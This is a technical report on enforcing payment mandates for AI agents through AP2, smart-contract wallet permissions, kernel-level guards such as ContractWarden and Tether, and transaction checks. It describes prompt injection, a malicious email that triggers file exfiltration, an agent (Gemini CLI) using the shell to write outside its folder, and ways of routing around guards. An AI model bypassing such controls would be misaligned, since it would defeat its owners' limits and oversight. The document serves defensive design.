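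In CapScope, an agent can pass on a capability only if the original allows every action the new one allows. This rule is enough for file permissions but not for budgets. If the treasury agent could delegate and gave each of two sub-agents a limit of $20,000 a day, neither limit would exceed the original, but together they would permit $40,000. The sub-agents' mandates therefore have to draw on one shared total. The problem grows with the number of agents involved. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* predicts chains in which an agent relies on data providers, wallet operators and other agents, any of which may affect whether a payment stays within the principal's mandate.

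### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns mandates into signed documents that merchants and payment companies can check. Google published the first version in 2025. Version 0.2, which *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) dates to April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent.

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. A shopping agent assembles the order and a merchant fulfils it. A credential provider supplies the means of payment, such as a token that stands in for a card, and a merchant payment processor handles the payment. The trusted surface is a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate, and no language model may operate it. The other roles may use a language model to communicate, but they must run their checks in deterministic code.

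AP2 has two kinds of mandate because merchants and payment companies need different information. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items. A Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Either kind can be closed, covering one specific purchase, or open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to put together.

When the user is present, AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the following steps:

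1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from the credential provider and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user. After the user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, it signs them as closed mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
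5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

When the user is absent, approval comes first:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with conditions such as a list of merchants and a maximum price.
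2. The user approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them, and then leaves.
3. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider and the merchant each receive the relevant open and closed mandates. They verify the signatures and check that the purchase meets the user's conditions. Payment then proceeds as before.

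The closed Checkout Mandate and the closed Payment Mandate are tied together because both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If someone attaches the Payment Mandate to a different checkout, the processor finds that the hashes do not match and refuses the payment. When the user is absent, the open Payment Mandate also contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so the agent cannot use money approved for one shopping task on another.

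Each open mandate must contain the agent's public key, because it does not yet name a specific transaction. Someone who copies the mandate cannot use it without the matching private key. Unless that key is in a separate signer, an attacker who takes over the agent's computer might obtain both and could then buy anything that meets the mandate's conditions until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time. In the specification's example, a user authorises up to $200 for a pair of limited-edition trainers, and the mandate lasts one hour.

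The merchant also needs a reason to trust the user's signature. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer vouches for the trusted surface, which signs with the user's credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs after asking the user. That company has to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, or the agent could approve its own mandates.

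AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines conditions that cover some of the treasury agent's rules directly, including a list of payees and a range of amounts. Its budget condition limits total spending under a mandate, so the company would have to sign a new mandate each day to enforce the $20,000 daily limit. None of the standard conditions measures the loss on a currency conversion. The company could define one that does by specifying its format and the algorithm that evaluates it, but a merchant or payment company that does not recognise a condition must treat it as failed.

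The budget condition depends on the payment history, as *M*(*t*, *h*) does. The verifier adds the new amount to all earlier spending under the mandate and approves the payment only if the total is within the budget. AP2 also instructs the agent not to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the last one. This is weak protection, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. Aviv and colleagues therefore require verifiers to reject reused mandates and enforce cumulative limits.

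Even a simple spending cap can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A verifier that read a limit of 20000 as dollars would allow 100 times what the user approved.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that standardisation will continue in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Google's AP2 can already run inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping by agent, but only when both the business and the shopping platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. AP2 version 0.2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. It also does not cover errors in what the agent drafts, because the signatures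 protect a mandate only once it exists.

### Mandates in smart-contract wallets

In a smart-contract wallet, the contract itself can enforce the mandate and keep the running total on the blockchain. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for applications to request such permissions. An application asks the wallet for permission to carry out transactions, and the user approves once.

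A typical permission gives the agent a session key. Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys 2026*, a guide from a crypto company, describes four limits on the key: a spending cap, a list of contracts, a list of functions within those contracts and an expiry time. ERC-7715 covers only the request for permission. According to Eco, two companion drafts cover how the wallet records its approval on the blockchain and how the account enforces it.

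MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an application that may spend 10 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, from the user's account each day to buy ether. In a later version of the guide, *Advanced Permissions*, the application can use a session account that holds no tokens, so an attacker who seizes that account gains only the permission. ERC-7715 was still a draft in April 2026, although several wallets had already adopted versions of it. Its central request has different names in the two MetaMask guides, and such a change can break an application built on a draft.

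ERC-8196 (Cronian and Johnson) is a standard under which a wallet acts only on proof that the owner's policy allows the action. It has reached final status, which settles its text but does not show that any particular wallet is secure. Each policy must specify the owner, the agent, the permitted actions and contracts, a maximum value per transaction, and start and end times. The owner can revoke the policy. A daily limit is optional, so a compliant policy can leave total spending uncapped.

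ERC-8196 sets amount limits in wei, the smallest unit of ether, but a stablecoin payment normally transfers no ether. The transaction calls the token's contract with a value of zero, and the attached data contains the supplier's address and the amount. A wallet that checked only the listed fields would find an approved contract and a value of zero, and would let the agent send any number of tokens to anyone. To enforce the treasury agent's $5,000 cap and supplier list, the wallet also has to decode the data.

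| Treasury rule | AP2 version 0.2 | Session-key permission | ERC-8196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per invoice | Amount range | A per-payment cap | Needs decoding of token transfers |
| Listed suppliers only | List of payees | A check on recipients, beyond the list of contracts | Needs decoding of token transfers |
| $20,000 a day | New mandate each day, with a total budget | Periodic allowance | Optional limit, with the same decoding |
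| $5,000 in conversion losses | New type of condition | Extra code | Extra code |
| Status | Published; work continues at FIDO | Draft (ERC-7715) | Final |

Other proposals are still drafts. *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026) defines mandates for agents that handle tokenized regulated assets. *ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026) proposes a separate, sandboxed wallet for agents as an alternative to session keys. Because a mandate written for one system does not work in another, Algithami calls for a common format for stating what a transaction should achieve and a standard record of each policy decision.

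### Rules that need judgement

A program can check whether an amount is below $5,000, whether a payee is on a list and whether a date has passed, but it cannot check whether a price is reasonable until someone defines "reasonable". In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are easy to check, but the location is harder because the mandate does not define "close".

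One solution is to replace the judgement with a list or a number before anyone signs. AP2 lets a Checkout Mandate list the acceptable items, so the user could approve particular seating blocks. The specification gives the example of a mandate that allows one pair of shoes, in either of two styles, and one pair of socks. An order with both pairs of shoes fails. The treasury mandate likewise replaces "a fair exchange rate" with a loss measured against a reference price. That loss is simple to calculate, but the source of the reference price becomes part of the trusted base, since a false price would let a bad trade pass.

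Lists work poorly when the user cannot foresee the options. AP2 therefore lets the merchant bring the user back into the transaction, for example when a request does not specify an exact product. The merchant or the credential provider can also return an error if it cannot evaluate a condition, and the user can then approve the closed mandates directly. This reduces the agent's autonomy but avoids treating a vague condition as met.

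ERC-8196 uses a risk score from a companion standard, ERC-8126, to determine whether an agent is trustworthy. Cronian, posting as cybercentry in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8126*, has announced that ERC-8126 is also final. The wallet refuses any agent whose score is above the owner's threshold, which is confusingly named the "minimum" verification score. This comparison is mechanical, but the assessment that produces the score is not, so the decision is only as reliable as that assessment.

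The remaining option is to let the model judge within limits that a program enforces. For example, the treasury agent could choose when to convert currency while the guard enforces the trade size and the loss budget. For invoices, the company can narrow the model's discretion further by requiring a matching purchase order. The guard would then check the supplier and amount against an order an employee has already approved, and send any invoice without a match to a person. The employee who placed the order would judge whether $4,200 was a reasonable price.

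## Enforcing a mandate below the model

A mandate limits an agent only if the agent cannot alter or bypass the program that enforces it. Several research systems meet this condition with a component their developers call a kernel or a trusted core. The term "kernel-enforced" can refer to two arrangements.

### Two meanings of "kernel-enforced"

In the literal sense, a kernel-enforced mandate is enforced by the operating system's kernel, the part that controls the hardware. An ordinary program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, and the kernel can block the call. On Linux, an administrator can add further checks by using eBPF to load small programs into the running kernel. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to control which files an agent may touch and when it may use the network. *ActPlane* (Zheng,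 Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to enforce rules such as "run the tests before committing code".

In a looser sense, the kernel is any small trusted core that the agent cannot alter. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a core that runs as an ordinary program and checks each tool call before the tool runs. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice, once. The core compares the recipient with Alice's address in a designated directory, confirms that the text came from the tool that removes private fields, and counts the attempts. The developers proved properties of the core in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. (Lean has its own "kernel", the component that checks the proofs, which is unrelated to the operating system's.)

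A payment guard is this looser kind of core. Unlike an operating system's kernel, it receives the whole transaction, so it can check the payee and the amount.

### What each layer can observe

Suppose the treasury agent sends the guard two requests to pay $4,200, one to a listed supplier and one to a thief. In both cases, the kernel handles a process that connects to a network address and sends a few hundred bytes. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that network system calls expose only the numerical address of the other computer. Programs usually encrypt the bytes before passing them to the kernel. A rule based only on files, processes and connections therefore cannot distinguish the two requests, so it cannot enforce the supplier list or, by the same argument, the $5,000 cap.

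Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects that use AI agents. A kernel could check 29% of the policies on a single event, such as a command or a file access, and another 16% on a sequence of events. Checking another 38% required reading file contents, which ActPlane does not do. The rest concerned matters such as reasoning and writing style.

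There are four places outside the model where a check can stop a payment, and each has different information.

| Place | Information available | Information missing | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system's kernel | Which process opens which file, starts which program or contacts which address | Payee, amount, purpose | An attacker in control of the kernel |
| Guard at the signer | The full transaction and all earlier requests to the guard | Payments by other routes; whether an invoice is genuine | Another route to the signer; a flaw in the guard; an altered mandate |
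| Smart contract | The call, the account's balance and the contract's own records at execution | Invoices and market prices, unless someone supplies them | A flaw in the contract; theft of the owner's key |
| Payment rail (card issuer, bank or broker) | Amount, merchant or receiving account, and the account's other payments | The agent's mandate, unless the company shares it | An error or intrusion at the institution |

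A limit set at the bank or in a smart contract can still hold after an attacker takes over the company's computers, but it covers only the account it is set on. If the company pays some suppliers by bank transfer and others in stablecoins, only a guard that handles both can enforce a combined limit of $20,000 a day.

Enforcement can also be split between these places. Ethereum's *ERC-8354* proposes a contract that, like an ERC-8196 wallet, acts only on proof that a policy permits the action. An engine outside the blockchain checks the action against the policy, which stays private. Amazon offers a control at the edge of its agent platform, outside the agent's code. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this control can cap a session's total financial exposure and require a person's approval for high-value actions.

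### Leaving only one route to the money

A guard can check only the requests it receives. An agent that can run other programs may bypass it, as Gemini CLI did when it used the command shell to write outside its folder. *Five safe actions can create a forbidden world*, a forum post on agent security, warns that a gateway becomes "advice rather than a boundary" if the agent keeps a shell, network route or credential that bypasses it.

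The kernel can close such routes without any information about payees or amounts. For every payment by the agent to pass the mandate's test *M*(*t*, *h*), four conditions are enough, provided the guard itself works correctly:

- The signer accepts requests only from the guard.
- The agent cannot read the credential with which the guard identifies itself to the signer.
- The agent cannot alter the guard's program, the mandate or the record of past payments.
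- The agent has no other means of payment, such as a browser logged in to the company's bank.

The signer enforces the first condition. When the agent and the guard share a machine, the kernel can enforce the next two by refusing the agent access to files and to the guard's process. It can also block connections to other payment services, but the company still has to keep those services' credentials off the machine. With these conditions in place, the kernel ensures that the agent can reach the money only through the guard, which checks the mandate.

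Agenra shows why the guard needs this help. It separates the agent from the trusted core with a Python language feature that Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code in the same process might reach the payment tool without going through the core, and the proofs about the core would not prevent this.

Kernel rules that identify programs by name can leave gaps. An ActPlane rule against the standard version of Git, a programming tool, would not apply to a custom version, although the custom version's file and network activity would still be visible. A rule to protect money should therefore cover any program's use of the guard's credential and the signer's address.

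Enforcing the mandate depends much less on the agent's kernel if the guard and signer run on a separate machine and the agent's machine holds no other payment credentials.

### Keeping the guard's totals

When a payment fails, the guard must either keep counting it against the allowance or restore the amount. Agenra deducts from the allowance before the tool runs and does not refund a failed attempt, because the outcome may be unknown. *ToolFence* (2026) reserves part of the allowance, as Schrock's draft also proposes, and releases it after verifying that the action did not happen. With Agenra, a network fault could use up the treasury agent's allowance and leave a genuine invoice unpaid. ToolFence avoids this, but a wrong verification would let the agent exceed its limit.

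A budget also does not distinguish payments the company wants from those it does not. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a case in which an injected call uses up the allowance, so the monitor refuses the call the user wanted.

When each permission in a mandate works only once, widening one can block a payment that was previously allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting files, which works the same way for payments. Suppose a mandate's first permission allows one payment to supplier B and its second allows one payment to supplier A. The guard uses the first unused permission that fits, so the agent can pay A and then B. If an employee widens the first permission to cover either supplier, paying A uses it up and the payment to B fails. The agent can also pay A twice, which the original mandate forbade.

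Their software checks whether a revision preserves the sequences of calls that used to work. In a test with 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved those sequences and none of the other 30. A revision that passes can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one payment to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second payment.

### ContractWarden

ContractWarden protects files that a person has declared as assets. Each asset gets one of three labels for the task:

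- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` makes the kernel refuse to let the task open, create, shorten, rename or delete the file.
- `no_egress` lets the task use the file on the machine, but any process that opens it loses access to the network.

A language model may suggest the labels, but a person has to confirm every one. The control program then rejects any contract that omits an asset, lists one twice or includes one that nobody declared. The model can work from names and descriptions without access to the file locations.

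The rules have to be in place before the agent's code runs, since even a brief gap could be long enough to copy a key. ContractWarden creates the task's process but keeps it from running while a privileged program installs the rules in the kernel, attaches them to that exact process and reads them back to confirm the installation. The process starts only after that confirmation. If any step fails, the process stays blocked and ContractWarden reverses the partial changes.

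A process that has lost network access could try to pass data to another process that still has it. ContractWarden therefore makes the restriction spread. Each process or file *x* has a state ⟨*L*(*x*), *E*(*x*)⟩, where *L* records which tasks have influenced it and *E* is 1 if it may not send data out. When information can pass from *x* to *y*, the kernel adds *x*'s state to *y*'s:

*L*(*y*) ← *L*(*x*) ∨ *L*(*y*) and *E*(*y*) ← *E*(*x*) ∨ *E*(*y*)

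The symbol ∨ means "or", so *E*(*y*) can change from 0 to 1 but not back. A new process inherits the state of the process that started it. A file acquires the state of any process that opens it for writing, and a process acquires the state of any file it opens for reading. Pipes and local sockets, which carry data between programs on one machine, pass the state from sender to receiver.

Suppose the company labels *payroll.csv* as `no_egress`, and a malicious email gets the agent to run a script that tries to send the file to an outside server:

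1. The script connects to the server and sends a greeting. Its *E* is 0, so the kernel permits both.
2. The script opens *payroll.csv*. The kernel permits this and sets the script's *E* to 1.
3. The script tries to send the salaries over the connection it already has. The kernel checks every send as well as every new connection, so it refuses.
4. The script writes the salaries to *notes.txt*, whose *E* becomes 1.
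5. Another program reads *notes.txt*. Its *E* becomes 1, and it cannot send data either.

A process that has read neither file keeps its network access. The script does not regain access if it loads a different program or if the company removes the label from *payroll.csv*. The kernel does not check what the script wrote, so a process that reads *notes.txt* would lose network access even if the file contained only the word "done".

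The rules above make ContractWarden awkward to use with a payment guard on the same machine. The guard would acquire the agent's state when it read a payment request, and could then lose access to its own credential or to a remote signer. ContractWarden has no procedure for lifting a restriction, and it cannot permit connections to one address while blocking the rest. Cui and colleagues suggest combining it with a container or with Landlock, another Linux security mechanism, to set the task's general permissions.

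The developers ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs met the criteria. The tests covered files, pipes and sockets, connections opened before the protected read, and six kinds of faulty installation. The repetitions show that the results are consistent, but they do not add new attacks. The developers also derived the tests from their own list of threats. One test confirms that the protection of a folder reaches only 31 levels of subfolders.

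In a virtual machine, ContractWarden increased the running time of three file-heavy programs by about 12% to 13%. On physical hardware the increase was 36% to 62%. The programs ran much faster there to begin with (about 0.8 to 1 second, against 11 to 15 seconds in the virtual machine), so the added checks took a larger share of the time. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model would probably slow down less. ActPlane added 33% to 61% to the running time of the same programs in the virtual machine, but Zheng and colleagues measured an increase of only 1.9% on complete agent tasks.

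ContractWarden does not protect undeclared assets or correct a label that a person chose wrongly. Its guarantees also fail if an attacker controls the kernel or has administrator rights. It covers only some of the ways programs and devices exchange data, and it does not track individual bytes or information that a program reveals indirectly through its behaviour.

### What Tether proves

Tether, a Google DeepMind system, tracks labels for individual files and lets the owner write more detailed rules than ContractWarden's three labels allow. It runs each command the agent proposes in a disposable layer over the file system and records the system calls. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, holds each outgoing request until the policy engine has checked it. Tether applies the file changes to the real system if the engine approves the command and discards them otherwise. Holding network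 requests is essential for payments because, unlike a file change, a payment request cannot be undone once the proxy has released it, even if the engine refuses a later step of the same command.

Tether infers a list of simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", from the system calls. In one of Sistla and colleagues' examples, an agent is allowed to upload a public report. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report, and Tether changes the report's label from public to sensitive. When the agent repeats the same upload command, the engine refuses it. The engine is "stateful" because its decisions depend on labels that earlier actions have changed. It does not yet count actions or add up amounts, so it could not enforce the treasury agent's daily limit.

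Lean has checked proofs of four properties of the policy language:

- Adding a rule that permits an action cannot override a rule that denies it.
- If one policy requires another, no rule can permit what the required policy refuses.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

It has also checked seven guarantees about the policy used in the experiments. They hold for every sequence of permitted actions, however long. One is that secret data never reaches a host outside the local network. Another is that, if the owner lists permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those hosts, the local network and the application's own services. Such a list could help keep the treasury agent away from other payment services, but not from a signer on the company's local network. The researchers used a language model to write proofs,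 but Lean checks every step, so this does not weaken them.

These proofs are about the list of inferred actions, so they apply to the real machine only if the list includes everything relevant that the command did. If Tether missed a copy, the duplicate of a secret file could keep a public label. The engine would then permit the upload without violating any theorem. Early versions did have such gaps, for example with hard links, which give one file several names. As the developers fixed these gaps over three versions, the success rate of an attacking agent fell from 40% to 0%. The trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the proxy, the software that records system calls, and Lean's compiler.

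Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents. It blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When given Tether's policy, Auto Mode stopped fewer harmless sessions (3.5%) but blocked fewer attacks (89.2%).

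The perfect score excludes sessions with background processes or database queries, which Tether can refuse but cannot follow in detail. It also excludes attacks recognisable only from their content, such as a malicious change to a file the agent may edit. A payment to the wrong supplier through the approved channel would be such an attack. False alarms could also become a burden because real attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, a 4.7% false-alarm rate would mean about 47 harmless sessions stopped for every attack.

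### How much each layer adds

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured the contribution of several checks by adding them in stages. In their full design, a control program outside the agent executes a request *x* only under this condition:

Execute(*x*) ⇔ *A*(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*) ∧ *V*(*x*) ∧ (*R*(*x*) ≤ *τ*)

*A* means the request carries a validly signed credential. *P* means it satisfies fixed rules about the requester's role, the data, the customer and delegated trust. *V* means the machine that will carry out the request has attested to running the expected code. *R* is a risk score, which must not exceed the threshold *τ* of 75. The design assumes the agent holds no credentials for its tools, because the control program adds them only after approving a request.

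The researchers generated ten sets of artificial requests. The main set contains 2,000 requests, of which 1,093 are attacks. The averages over the ten sets were:

| Checks in place | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions by role | 70.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus separation between customers | 74.3% | 0% |
| External policy with a risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| The same, plus credential checks, attestation or both | 77.5% | 4.3% |

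Most of the improvement over role permissions came from an ordinary access rule that keeps each customer's data separate. The cryptographic checks added less than one percentage point, but they stopped forged or transferred credentials that every other rule accepted. In a further test, some requests had a bad credential, some came from a tampered machine, and some had both problems. Across the ten sets, 92 such requests got past the policy. Credential checks alone caught 61, attestation alone caught 58, and the two together caught all 92.

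Even with every check in place, 46.6% of the prompt injections in the main set succeeded, as did 57.9% of the attacks that planted false information in the agent's memory. These attacks used permitted tools on permitted data, so only the risk score could have identified them. Lowering the risk-score threshold to 25 blocked 99.9% of all attacks but also refused 89.9% of legitimate requests. The exact rates depend on how the researchers generated the attacks. The rates also do not measure operating-system isolation, because the prototype only simulated that layer.

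A second experiment, closer to payments, used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection. Ali and colleagues' gateway required every recipient to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. Risky actions, such as changing a scheduled payment, also needed a matching word in the request. The experiment replayed the calls each attack needs, as if the agent had fully obeyed the injection. The gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks (88.9%) and allowed all the necessary calls in 91 of 97 legitimate tasks. In the banking scenarios, it blocked 143 of 144 attacks and allowed 15 of 16 tasks.

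The banking result supports checking payees in the guard. The gateway did worse when the recipient was legitimate but the content was harmful, such as when an attacker had the agent send a colleague a phishing link. A fake invoice in a listed supplier's name would pass for the same reason. The replay also cannot show whether a live agent would work around a refusal.

For payments, the first prototype would also need a safeguard against repeated requests. Its credentials do not expire and it keeps no record of those it has accepted, so an exact repeat of a valid request passes and could lead it to approve the same invoice twice. The full set of checks took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds per request, excluding network delays, so speed is not an obstacle.

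### Trading limits under the broker's control

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced similar controls for automated stock trading with rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers had been letting customers' programs trade under the broker's identity, in some cases with no check before an order reached the exchange. The rule effectively banned this unchecked access, which traders called "naked" access.

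The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, which would add up to 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. The rule therefore requires automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The checks must also catch orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The broker has to measure its exposure by the orders it has entered, rather than wait to see which ones execute, just as a payment guard has to count payments it has approved.

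These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose program is trading cannot raise its own limit. The broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker, but not the financial limits. Firms still need a sound procedure for raising limits, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, includes a question about how they train traders to request one-off increases. The rule's requirements continued unchanged in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025).

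The brokerage firm Knight Capital was already subject to the rule when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market:

1. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
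2. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
3. On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function on that server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It had checks against erroneous orders, but most of them ran before orders reached the faulty program. The 212 original orders were legitimate, and no check compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and employees had to notice any problem. While trying to fix the fault, employees removed the new code from the other seven servers,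 which made those servers run the old function too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The treasury agent's guard could fail in the same way if another program split or repeated payments after the guard approved them. The guard therefore has to check each final transaction, and the signer must sign only the exact transaction the guard approved. The limits also have to block payments automatically, because an alert would let the agent keep paying until someone read it.

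## Making the check hold when the transaction executes

Even when the signer signs exactly the transaction the guard approved, the outcome can differ from the one the guard checked. What the company gets from a transaction such as "sell 25,000 USDC on this exchange" depends on prices, contract code and token settings when it executes. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, uses the term "state drift" for a change in any of these conditions between the check and the execution. Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". *TxT* (2023), a testing framework for Ethereum, dealt with an early form of it, in which a transaction that passes a test can take a different path through the code when someone later submits it for real.

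### A price, a program and a fee

Suppose the company extends the treasury agent's mandate to let it also buy WETH, a token exchangeable one for one for ether. It buys from a pool, a contract that holds two tokens and sets the price from the amounts it holds. This pool has 5,000,000 USDC and 2,000 WETH, which implies a price of $2,500 per WETH. Ignoring fees, a common type of pool keeps the product of the two amounts constant, here at 10 billion. After the agent adds 25,000 USDC, the pool must keep 10,000,000,000 / 5,025,000 = 1,990.05 WETH, so the agent receives 9.95 WETH.

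Another trader notices the pending transaction and carries out a sandwich attack. The trader first buys WETH with 117,000 USDC, which raises the price, so the agent gets only 9.50 WETH for the same money. The trader then sells the WETH back for a profit of about $1,130 before fees, nearly all of it at the company's expense.

An administrator can also replace the program of an upgradeable contract. Such a contract uses a proxy, which has a fixed address and forwards each call to a second contract containing the program. The administrator can point the proxy at a different program without changing the address on the company's allowlist. According to *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024), upgradeable proxies made up 3% of a set of 44 million contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that only 583 of 32,186 Ethereum proxies had ever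 changed programs. Upgrades are therefore rare, but a dishonest administrator can choose when to make one.

The last example is a token that deducts a fee from every transfer. *CRPWarner* (2024) shows contract code that lets the token's owner set this fee to any value, including 100%, which leaves the recipient with nothing. If the treasury agent paid the $4,200 invoice in such a token and the owner raised the fee from zero to 50% after the check, the supplier would receive $2,100. The company's balance would fall by the expected $4,200, so a check on that balance alone would miss the problem. Four of the 78 leading tokens examined in *End-user Comprehension of Transfer Risks in Smart Contracts* (2024) charged a transfer fee, and one allowed an increase.

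An allowlist cannot catch any of these changes if the contract is already on it, because the address and the function stay the same. A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the current blockchain, so a correct result may be wrong a minute later. A person or language model that approves the transaction before signing has the same problem. *WalletProbe* (2025) found that all ten browser wallets and security extensions with a transaction simulator were vulnerable. They simulated one transaction at a time, so an attacker could mislead them by getting another transaction executed just before the simulated one.

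Thieves have used this gap. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered visitors a small payment in ether. The victim's wallet simulated the transaction and showed a tiny gain. The site's operators then changed the contract's state, and about 30 seconds later the victim signed the transaction, which emptied the wallet. SC Media's *transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets* puts the loss at 143.45 ETH, or about $460,000.

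### How much ordinary transactions drift

Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, measured how much results depend on timing. They took transactions from September 2025 on Ethereum and on Base, a faster network built on top of it, and reran them on earlier blockchain states. Even with the state from the start of the same block, an average of 21.5% of the values a transaction wrote to storage on Ethereum and 32.2% on Base differed from the real ones. With the state from 20 blocks earlier (about four minutes on Ethereum and 40 seconds on Base), the figures rose to 40.4% and 56.9%. These differences are often harmless, since every trade changes a pool's balances, so a guard cannot simply require the result to match the simulation exactly.

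For trades, the more useful measure is the price. Several companies compete to build each Ethereum block, and the network uses only one of their proposals. Canidio and Pahari (2025), in *Becoming Immutable*, obtained 15,097 losing proposals from eight minutes in December 2024 and calculated the price each trade would have received in each of them. For half of the trades, at least two-thirds of the outcomes were within 0.043% of that trade's average price. For 7% of trades, at least a third of the outcomes were more than 1% away from the average. About 21% of users' transactions missed the winning block and had to wait for a later one, which gave prices more time to move. The sample is short, and prices could vary much more on a volatile day.

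A company can try to prevent sandwich attacks by sending its transactions privately instead of through the public queue. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, looked for attacks on transactions protected this way over the three years to June 2026. They found 30,607 on private Ethereum transactions and 28 million on Solana, which has no public queue, but none on Arbitrum or Monad. On Ethereum, some leaks came from auctions that show pending trades to bots, which are supposed to trade only after the user. Private sending may still be worthwhile, but it does not protect against an administrator who replaces a program or a token owner who raises a fee.

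### Proof-Gated Signing

Proof-Gated Signing makes a transaction conditional on an acceptable result. The guard specifies which results the company will accept, and the company's smart-contract wallet tests the actual result before making it final, so the guard does not have to predict what will happen. This is possible because a blockchain transaction is atomic, meaning that either all of its steps take effect or none do. If a step fails, the network reverts the transaction, undoing everything except the fee.

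Many exchanges already let a trader set a minimum output for a swap. But the agent normally chooses that minimum, and in several of Ghosh's attacks a misled agent set it to zero. A minimum output also protects only the token the trader is buying, so it would not catch a small transfer to a thief that the agent had added to the same transaction.

The guard starts by simulating the proposed transaction and recording its effects on the wallet. It then applies four structural rules:

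- Money sent to ordinary accounts may go only to approved payees, within each payee's cap.
- No untrusted party may be left with permission to withdraw tokens from the wallet.
- Contracts that the wallet owns must keep their owner.
- Tokens without a known price may not enter or leave the wallet.

Next, the guard measures the cost. For each asset *a*, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, πₐ the amount that approved payees receive as payment, and *p*ₐ the price. The unexplained loss *L* and the outflow value *V* are

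*L* = −Σ Δₐ*p*ₐ − Σ πₐ*p*ₐ

*V* = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ) *p*ₐ

*L* is the value that left the wallet without buying anything of equal value or reaching an approved payee. *V* is everything that left except payments to approved payees. The policy requires that

*L* ≤ *sV* + *f* and *W* + *L* ≤ *W*max

where *W* is the loss so far in the session. In the experiments, *s* was 3%, *f* was $25 and the session budget *W*max was $5,000, the same as the treasury agent's loss budget. The 3% leaves room for ordinary trading costs, and the $25 keeps the guard from refusing very small trades over trivial amounts.

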